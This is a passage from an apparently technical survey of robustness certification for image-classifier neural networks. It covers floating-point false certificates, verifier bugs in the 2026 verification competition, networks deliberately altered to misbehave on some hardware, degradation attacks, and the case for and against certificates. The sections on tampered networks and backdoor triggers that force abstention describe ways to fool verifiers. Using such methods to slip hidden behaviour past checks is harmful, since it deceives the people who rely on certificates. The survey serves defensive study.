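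For neural networks they used only the loose count. In one test, they moved each picture in steps of 0.00001 until a normally trained network with 100 hidden units changed its label, then used a mixed-integer verifier to check the whole distance travelled. Every check should have failed, since the attack had just found a counterexample at that distance, but the verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 pictures, or 15.83 per cent. Each radius ended just past a point where the label changed, so even a tiny numerical error could change the result. The test therefore doesn't show that 16 per cent of certificates at a customary ε are false.

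Randomized smoothing was vulnerable too. On MNIST the attack succeeded on up to 21.11 per cent of pictures, far above the certificates' stated failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which does not account for rounding.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, separated two questions: whether false certificates exist at all, and whether they occur at radii that matter. The certifier under test calculates a constant L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. It certifies a picture if

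$$m(x) > L\,\varepsilon$$

L usually overstates the network's sensitivity, and that slack might absorb any rounding error. This certifier computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so only rounding in the network itself could produce a false certificate.

The first search looked for points very close to a decision boundary, using networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. It found false certificates on all three, at radii that depended on the number format:

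| Format | ℓ2 radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The usual radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, at least 70,000 times the largest float32 radius. Changing one pixel value by one grey level moves a picture by 0.0039, so any two different 8-bit pictures are farther apart than these float32 pairs. The float16 radii are less reassuring, since the largest would allow one pixel value to change by two grey levels.

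In the second search, Murray ran PGD on unmodified test images at the usual radii, allowing only 8-bit images as counterexamples, and found no false certificates on any of the three float32 networks. The failed attacks don't prove that none exist, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images passed the check by a comfortable margin.

### Networks built to mislead

The results are much worse if someone has tampered with the network. Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST network so that it works normally on some machines and mislabels almost everything on others. One version had an accuracy of 98.11 per cent in float64 and 0.11 per cent in float32. The accuracy of another depended on the order in which numbers were added. On the same graphics processor and with the same PyTorch library, it was 0.11 per cent when the network processed one picture at a time and 98.11 per cent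 when it processed ten.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of these images. All ten configurations missed the behaviour that depended on precision. All ten also missed the hardest of three networks that depended on the order of addition, though that network had behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried. Six configurations, including β-CROWN, a component of the 2026 competition winner, missed the second-hardest network, and none missed the easiest.

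Murray altered weights as well, and this time the false certificates appeared at the usual radii. The altered MNIST network was 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 before, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the change. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and PGD found counterexamples for 24 of them.

The next table separates ordinary networks from special ones. Two of Jin and colleagues' networks are in the special group because training forced their hidden weights to be positive.

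| Test | Network | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, linear, strict count | ordinary | up to 0.16% of images |
| Jin and colleagues, mixed-integer verifier | ordinary | 15.83%, at radii just past a label change |
| Murray, usual radii | ordinary | none found |
| Jin and colleagues, mixed-integer verifier | positive weights | 60.76%, at radii just past a label change |
| Jin and colleagues, β-CROWN | positive weights, one hidden unit | 2.6%, at radii just past a label change |
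| Murray, usual radii | altered | 0.25% on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion MNIST, 7.9% on CIFAR-10 |
| Szász and colleagues | altered | every verifier missed at least two networks |

Rounding is therefore a minor risk for someone who trains a float32 network and certifies it at a commonly used ε, but a serious one for anyone who relies on a certificate to rule out hidden behaviour in a network from a stranger.

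### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifier bugs can occur without a special network or a picture near the decision boundary. *SoundnessBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples hidden from PGD. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the competition's version of the benchmark had a counterexample. The 2026 competition also included 100 networks that encode logical formulas, much like the construction used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Half the formulas have a solution, and the right verdict for each is known in advance, so this benchmark can reveal both kinds of error.

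Ladner and colleagues published error counts for the regular track of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no errors.

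The first column counts both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. The detailed results fit that explanation. On an aircraft maintenance benchmark, the leading tools found 17 counterexamples, while Agate received 17 penalties and no credit for counterexamples. So most of Agate's 955 errors probably weren't false proofs.

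SobolBox shows why a low error count is weak evidence of soundness. It samples the network's outputs and can report a property as proven if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet it had only two errors. When tools give different answers, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore avoid a penalty for a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample. Using the known answers of benchmarks such as SoundnessBench to settle such cases is still an idea for future competitions.

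### Why the competition tightened its rules

Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the limits of a problem by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. But a tolerance on the input enlarges the box. The two-input network from the earlier examples is robust for ε below 5/14, or about 0.3571, so a verifier can correctly prove it robust at ε = 0.357. With a tolerance of 0.001, another tool could submit the point (0.358, 0.358) as a counterexample, because the margin there is −0.012. The competition would count both verdicts as correct, although they contradict each other.

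The organisers now require every input submitted as a counterexample to lie exactly within the specified limits. They run each input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points but can't use it to overturn another tool's proof.

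Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference run rounds its results too. A proof that is correct in real arithmetic could still be judged wrong because rounding in that run makes the classifier mislabel an image. Using a fixed software version makes such a verdict reproducible, but a different machine might give another one.

### Trusting a verifier that an AI tool wrote

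Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN-style bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

Unlike its 1,161 counterexamples, Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs are not easy to check. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 of the regular track's 3,373 problems, which leaves 2,191 that could have a proof. It proved 1,982 of those, so the two tools must agree on at least 1,738 proofs, or 89 per cent of Vibecheck's total.

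That and the absence of any recorded error are good evidence against frequent bugs, but weaker evidence against rare ones. The two tools use related methods and may share a mistake. The benchmarks were also public before the teams submitted their tools, so the developers could test on them. A new type of network might expose errors that these benchmarks didn't.

SoundnessBench found bugs in three verifiers that people wrote by hand, too. A verifier can guard against bugs by testing itself. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the computed bounds. A value outside them reveals a bug, but ACT's ten errors show that such checks don't catch everything, at least in the version that competed. Checking each proof separately is a stronger safeguard, and it then doesn't matter who wrote the verifier.

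### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can record why each part of its search contains no counterexample. In the two-input network at ε = 0.35, the sum s of the inputs lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Suppose that some input gives a margin of zero or less. There are two cases:

1. If the second hidden unit is on, the margin is 5 − 7s, so 7s must be at least 5. But s is at most 0.7, so 7s is at most 4.9.
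2. If the unit is off, the margin is 1 + s, so s must be at most −1. But s is at least −0.7.

Both cases are impossible, so the network is robust. The verifier only needs to record the split and the multipliers that produce each contradiction, such as the 7 in the first case. Such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, by Farkas' lemma. A checker can confirm the contradictions by multiplying and adding, without repeating the search.

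Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a certified checker for the proofs that Marabou produces. Users then have to trust the small checker and the description of the problem instead of the whole verifier, but the proof must record every finished branch. If each split makes two subproblems, a search with 2,535 subproblems would end in 1,268 contradictions, each with multipliers for up to thousands of constraints. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require them.

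A checked proof removes the risk of bugs in the search, but it still describes a network that computes in real-number arithmetic. The certifier that Murray tested was formally verified but still issued false certificates.

### Allowing for rounding

Shrinking every certified radius by a constant does not always correct for rounding errors, whatever constant is chosen. Jin and colleagues could easily construct a linear classifier for which a reduction of 0.1 was too small. When they computed the radius with interval arithmetic instead, their attack success rate on randomly generated linear classifiers fell from about 50 per cent by the loose count to zero by both counts. This method corrects for rounding in the certifier, but rounding in the network needs a separate allowance.

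Murray adds a term D to the condition for a certificate:

$$m(x) > L\,\varepsilon + D$$

D limits how far rounding can move the margin anywhere within ε of the picture. A larger L couldn't do the same job, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two pictures are. Limits of this kind start from the error of a single operation. For a sum of n numbers, a standard result is

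$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \;\le\; (n-1)\,u\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. The limit holds for every order of addition. For the sum of 1, 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, it is about 6. The result must therefore lie between about −4 and 8, which covers both 2 and 0 but is much wider than necessary.

With such generous allowances, a verifier certifies fewer images. Murray found that GPUPoly, an earlier verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding, certified almost nothing in float32 on four of five image networks. The new method lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, and measuring the network in float64 before deployment recovered most of those. The method takes milliseconds per image, but it covers only fully connected networks with activation functions that add no rounding, such as ReLU.

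The theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified. Murray used generative AI for both. Rocq checks the proof no matter how it was written, so Murray's audit could focus on the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems.

Another option is to fix how the network computes. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the network always computes in the same way and the verifier follows its exact order, precision and rounding. The certificate then applies only to that setup, so a new library or batch size may invalidate it. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where designers can limit the rounding error in advance.

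The most direct remedy is to verify the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats a network as C code and reasons about its floating-point operations. Its benchmark has 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, while the TinyImageNet network in the 2026 competition has 3.6 million.

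## What a certificate is worth when the incoming image may already be attacked

The certificates described so far are for clean test images with known labels. A classifier in use receives images from strangers, and any of these images may already contain an adversarial perturbation. In that case the verifier has neither the clean image nor its correct label, so it can only examine the altered image.

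### Certifying in advance and certifying on arrival

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) distinguishes two guarantees. Certifying a test set before deployment gives a distributional guarantee, which describes future pictures on average. Running the certifier on each picture as it arrives gives an individual guarantee for that picture.

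The distributional guarantee holds because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove this for the whole population of pictures in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, assuming that pictures of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no change up to ε alters a picture's true class. A test set is only a sample, but Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error. With 10,000 independent test images, the measured figure has at most a 5 per cent chance of being more than 1.2 points too high. The standard CIFAR-10 competition network has a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at 2/255 on the test set, so its certified accuracy for the population is at least about 64.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

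That figure holds only if the pictures, before any attack, come from the same source as the test set. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) points out that this is hard to guarantee in practice, especially with an attacker involved. A certificate computed when a picture arrives doesn't need this assumption, because it concerns that particular picture.

Write F(x′) for the label that the network gives to an incoming picture x′. With a check on arrival, the classifier becomes

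$$F^{\perp}(x') = \begin{cases} F(x') & \text{if the verifier proves that the label is constant within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x'\\ \perp & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ⊥ means that the classifier refuses to answer. The verifier can check only that the label is constant, because nobody has told it the correct one.

### Why a successful attack fails the check

Let x be the clean image and x′ = x + δ the attacked one, where no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. Suppose the network classifies x correctly but misclassifies x′.

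1. Subtracting δ from x′ gives x back, and −δ is exactly as large as δ. The clean picture therefore lies in the box of size ε around the attacked one.
2. The network gives x and x′ different labels, so its label is not constant in that box.
3. A sound verifier therefore can't certify x′ at radius ε, and the classifier refuses to answer.

Every picture that passes the check therefore has the same label as its clean original. The check doesn't require the original or knowledge of whether the attacker used FGSM, PGD or something new. Mangal and colleagues state as a theorem that a picture that passes is not an adversarial example.

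The theorem assumes that the attack stayed within ε in the norm the verifier checked, and that the verifier is sound for the network as it runs on the real machine. It guarantees only that the attack did not change the label. If the network already misclassifies the clean picture of a cat as a dog, the altered picture can pass the check with the label "dog".

The first step also needs a perturbation that can be undone exactly, and rotations can't be. For example, if a row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 is shifted by half a pixel, with each new pixel the average of two neighbours, the bright pixel becomes two pixels of 0.5. Shifting back gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 instead of 0, 1, 0. Rotating a picture causes the same kind of blur, so certifying a rotated picture against further rotations guarantees nothing about the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore work backwards from the received picture to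 a range of possible values for each pixel of the original. They then calculate an upper limit on the blurring error over all those possible originals and use randomized smoothing to account for it.

### The check on the two-input network

The two-input network used earlier to compare verifiers has a margin of 1 + s when the sum s of its inputs is at most 0.5, and 5 − 7s above that. The clean input is (0, 0). An exact verifier gives these certified radii for the clean input and three altered ones, where the radius is the distance over which the label stays the same, right or wrong:

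| Input | Distance from (0, 0) | Margin | Label | Certified radius | Check at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | right | 0.357 | passes |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 1.4 | right | 0.157 | refused |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.6 | wrong | 0.043 | refused |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −9 | wrong | 0.643 | passes |

The label changes where s = 5/7. At (0.4, 0.4), s is 0.8, and lowering each input by 0.043 brings it down to 5/7. A check at 0.4, the size of the attack, must therefore deny this input a certificate, and it does so easily.

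At (1, 1), s is 2, so both inputs have to fall by 0.643 before the label changes. The wrong answer passes a check at 0.3 and would also pass one at 0.6. This is consistent with the theorem, because the attack moved each input by 1, and the answer would fail a check at 1.

The check at 0.3 also rejects (0.4, 0.4), although that attack is larger than 0.3. Two inputs that have different labels and both pass a check at radius r must be more than 2r apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within r of both and would need both labels. So if the clean picture would pass, the attacker needs a change of more than 2r to get a wrong label past the check. Along the diagonal in this example, the attacker needs a change of 0.657.

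The extra protection disappears if the clean image would fail the check. At r = 0.4, the clean input (0, 0) fails. An attack of exactly twice that radius moves it to (0.8, 0.8), which passes because its wrong label has a certified radius of 0.443.

### Forcing the classifier to refuse

The network classifies the input (0.2, 0.2) correctly, and no change of up to 0.3 to the clean input can produce a wrong label. The check at 0.3 still rejects (0.2, 0.2) because the box around it extends to (0.5, 0.5), which the network misclassifies. An attacker can therefore send this input to prevent any answer.

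*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that every defence based on checking local robustness has this weakness, even with a complete verifier. It also demonstrates degradation attacks on leading certified defences.

A clean picture must be robust up to 2ε to be safe from forced refusals, because the attacker can move it by ε and the check covers another ε around the moved picture. For example, Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5. With a check at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it would answer 46 per cent of clean pictures correctly, which is its certified accuracy at that radius. If an attacker may change every picture by up to 0.5, the guarantee drops to about 37 per cent, its certified accuracy at 1.0, because moving a picture by 0.5 lowers its true certified radius by at most 0.5.

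The harm a refusal does depends on what happens next. If a person examines every refused picture, an attacker can overload that person. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* describes a backdoor in the network that makes the certifier abstain whenever a trigger appears, so the system constantly has to use its fallback.

### Large certificates for wrong labels

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that produces images much like the input (1, 1), in that they are wrongly classified, far from the original in norm, and certified. The attack sets no limit on the norm. It favours smooth changes that mostly lighten or darken regions, which can be large in norm and still look natural, and it looks for a wrong label that stays the same for nearby images. In one example, a smoothed classifier labels a black swan as a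 hook and certifies the answer.

These certificates are true. No change within the certified radius would make the network label the altered swan differently. If the network classified the original correctly, the theorem also implies that the attack was larger than that radius.

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attacked images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones. Their measurements support this for CIFAR-10, where the averages at σ = 0.5 were 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the averages were almost equal at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 0.5 the attacked images had the smaller average, 0.38 compared with 0.61. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, which may have weakened it. Networks trained with interval bounds were vulnerable too. On nine small CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, about 33 per cent of attacked images received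 a certificate for a wrong class, while 28 per cent of natural images received one for the right class.

A large certified radius is therefore poor evidence that a label is correct. The swan still looks like a swan, unlike the altered MNIST digits that people relabelled, so its certified label is clearly wrong.

### Networks trained to abstain

Complete verifiers and randomized smoothing are usually too slow to check each image as it arrives. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built the check into the network as an extra output.

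Their method needs a limit K_i on how much the score of class i can change per unit of ℓ2 distance, anywhere in the input space. This is called a Lipschitz bound. If j is the class with the highest score, the score for abstaining is

$$f_\perp(x) = \max_{i\neq j}\big\{f_i(x) + (K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big\}$$

The formula assumes the worst case for class j within ε, in which its score falls and a rival's score rises as fast as their limits allow. It adds both changes to the rival's score, so that only one score has to be adjusted. The result is the abstaining score, f_⊥, and the network abstains if this is the highest output. Suppose the picture scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.8 for "dog", and each score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. At ε = 0.2, the abstaining score is 3.8 + 0.8 = 4.6, so the network answers "cat". At ε = 0.4, it is 5.4, so the network abstains. A tighter version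 directly limits how fast the difference between the two scores can change.

During training, abstaining never counts as the right answer, so the ordinary loss penalises the network unless it is both correct and certifiably robust. This pushes down the Lipschitz bounds as well as the errors. The bounds are products of one limit per layer, like those that Szegedy and colleagues derived in 2013. They don't depend on the picture, so they can be calculated once after training. Each check then takes almost no computation beyond running the network.

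The computed bound was above ten million for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, which could certify nothing, and 15.8 for the network trained to abstain. The next table compares three classifiers on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 (about 0.14), which is enough to change every value in the picture by about two thirds of a grey level.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to certify the test set |
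|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Trained to abstain | 77.0% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | over 10 hours |

The abstaining network would classify 77.0 per cent of unattacked images correctly, but it withholds about a quarter of those correct answers, or 18.6 percentage points. Part of that loss comes from a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues found by direct search that the true constant was at least 70 per cent of the computed bound, and they estimate that a perfectly tight bound could raise certified accuracy to at most about 64 per cent.

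Global robustness means that no two pictures within ε of each other receive different answers, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. To achieve this, it is enough for the network to answer only when it can prove that no change of size ε/2 or less would alter its answer. If two pictures within ε of each other both pass this check, the picture halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so all three must get the same answer. However, the network might still abstain on a clean picture and answer wrongly on an attacked version of it. To guarantee that it refuses every successful attack of size ε, the check must cover the full ε.

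Bugs in a certifier also matter more when an attacker chooses the picture. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, 2025) reports that the original implementation of this method certified any picture whose class scores were all equal, whatever the value of ε. A tie means a margin of zero, so the certifier should have refused to certify the picture. Exact ties are rare in a test set and would hardly affect certified accuracy, but an attacker with a copy of the network can search for one.

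Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that training a network to detect attacks and making it robust are closely related problems. Suppose that a classifier with a detector answers every clean picture correctly and, within ε of a clean picture, either answers correctly or rejects the input. To label an altered picture x′, one can search everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, then use the classifier's label for that picture. If the attacker moved the clean picture by at most ε/2, the clean picture is within range, so the search always finds an accepted picture. Any picture it finds is within ε of the clean one, so its label is right. The result is a robust classifier at ε/2, although the search would take far too long to use.

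The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, so those claims were probably overstated.

### The case for ℓp certificates

Mangal and colleagues wrote their paper because certified defences had seen little practical use. They argue for research on certified ℓp robustness from three premises (ℓp is the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞).

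Robustness is worth having for three reasons. Adversarial examples are a security problem, and larger models and training sets have not removed them. They also show that a network relies on patterns irrelevant to the class, which Mangal and colleagues compare to a classifier calling a cat a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. Finally, a robust network may make a larger system safer. Work on autonomous systems with cameras has derived stronger safety guarantees from more accurate classifiers, and networks tend to be more accurate on pictures where they are locally robust. This last argument is the weakest because it rests on a correlation, and Mangal and colleagues call the effect on whole systems relatively unexplored.

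**Attacks with a limited norm are the right place to start.** Critics call the limit unrealistic because real attackers don't have to respect it and because it assumes they can control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues before them, answer that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. A proof also needs an exact definition of "similar pictures", and nobody has one that matches human judgement. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The methods also extend beyond pixel changes, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation.

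Certificates can end the contest between attacks and defences, because a proof doesn't depend on the attack, whether it covers a test set or a picture on arrival. The loss of accuracy also need not be permanent. Yang and colleagues showed that well-separated classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and their result extends to certificates. For such data there is a function whose margin, divided by its Lipschitz constant, is exactly the distance to the nearest change of label. The Lipschitz check, which takes little compute, would certify that full distance. But the theorem proves only that the function exists, and training may never find it.

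Mangal and colleagues conclude that certificates are mainly useful for networks trained to be certified, because verifying other networks is usually too slow. They expect the most from Lipschitz bounds, which are fast enough to use on each image as it arrives. Interval bounds are also fast.

### The case against relying on them

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue the opposing case in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. Their central objection is what they call "detection without distinction". A certificate gives a distance around the input image within which the label does not change. It looks the same whether the image is clean and correctly labelled or is an adversarial example, and whether the nearest change of label from that example leads back to the right class or to another wrong one.

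They give the extreme example of a smoothed classifier that returns the same label for every picture, with 75 per cent of the vote. With σ = 0.5, every picture would have a certified radius of about 0.34, but the certificates would be worthless.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, as papers often describe it, only if the label is known to be right, which is the case for a test set but not for a picture from a stranger. They worry that users will take "certified" to mean "secure" and neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater". Certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack guided by certificates often produced smaller perturbations than comparable attacks. Cullen and colleagues therefore want certificates shown only to people with trusted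 access to the model.

They also find certificates hard to interpret in practice, because a radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know whether the nearest picture of another class is 1 or 100 away. They recommend testing on data closer to real uses, comparing the computing needs of different methods, and developing shared, audited code, as researchers in data privacy have done.

Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect that presenting certificates as guarantees will make users complacent. The second is that certificates are still a tool for specialists, who know the limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that specialists also need those limits stated clearly, and that managers without technical training may overestimate what a certificate means. Both replies depend on how people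 behave. The paper cites studies of how users understand privacy guarantees, but none of people who use certified classifiers, so the danger is plausible but untested.

### Where the two sides differ

The two papers' results seem to contradict each other, but both are correct under their own assumptions about the size of the attack. Mangal and colleagues assume an attack no larger than ε and prove that a picture that passes the check is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues agree that such an attack can't change a certified label, but their theorem, which makes no assumption about the attack's size, states that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the picture.

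They also use "attacked" differently. On the two-input network, an attacker might move the clean input to (0.1, 0.1), which has a certified radius of 0.257 and passes a check at 0.2. This input has been attacked in the sense that someone altered it, but its label is still right. A certificate can establish that a change within the limit had no effect on the label, but not whether anyone made such a change.

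The disagreement is about how much a deployed system can rely on the limit, which depends on the system. If the changes come from a camera with a known maximum error per pixel, the limit follows from the hardware, and a certificate computed for the incoming image is a strong guarantee. If they come from someone who only has to avoid notice, the images that Ghiasi and colleagues made are evidence that the limit won't hold. Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness a minimum requirement, which is a good reason to demand it from a network but not to trust a particular certified answer.

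Cullen and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they argue that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate. With the standard CIFAR-10 competition network at 2/255, a check on arrival would refuse at least 17.5 per cent of clean images, the gap between the network's clean and certified accuracy. If one incoming image in a thousand is a successful attack and the check refuses all of these, at most about one refusal in 176 would be an attack. A refusal is therefore a reason to use the fallback, but only weak evidence of tampering.

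### What law and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not set an ε or require a proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, gives a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. A certified accuracy, reported with its norm and ε, could therefore be part of the evidence about adversarial examples, but not about poisoned data or confidentiality. Cullen and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework both call for continuous monitoring of risks,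 which a single certification before deployment doesn't provide.
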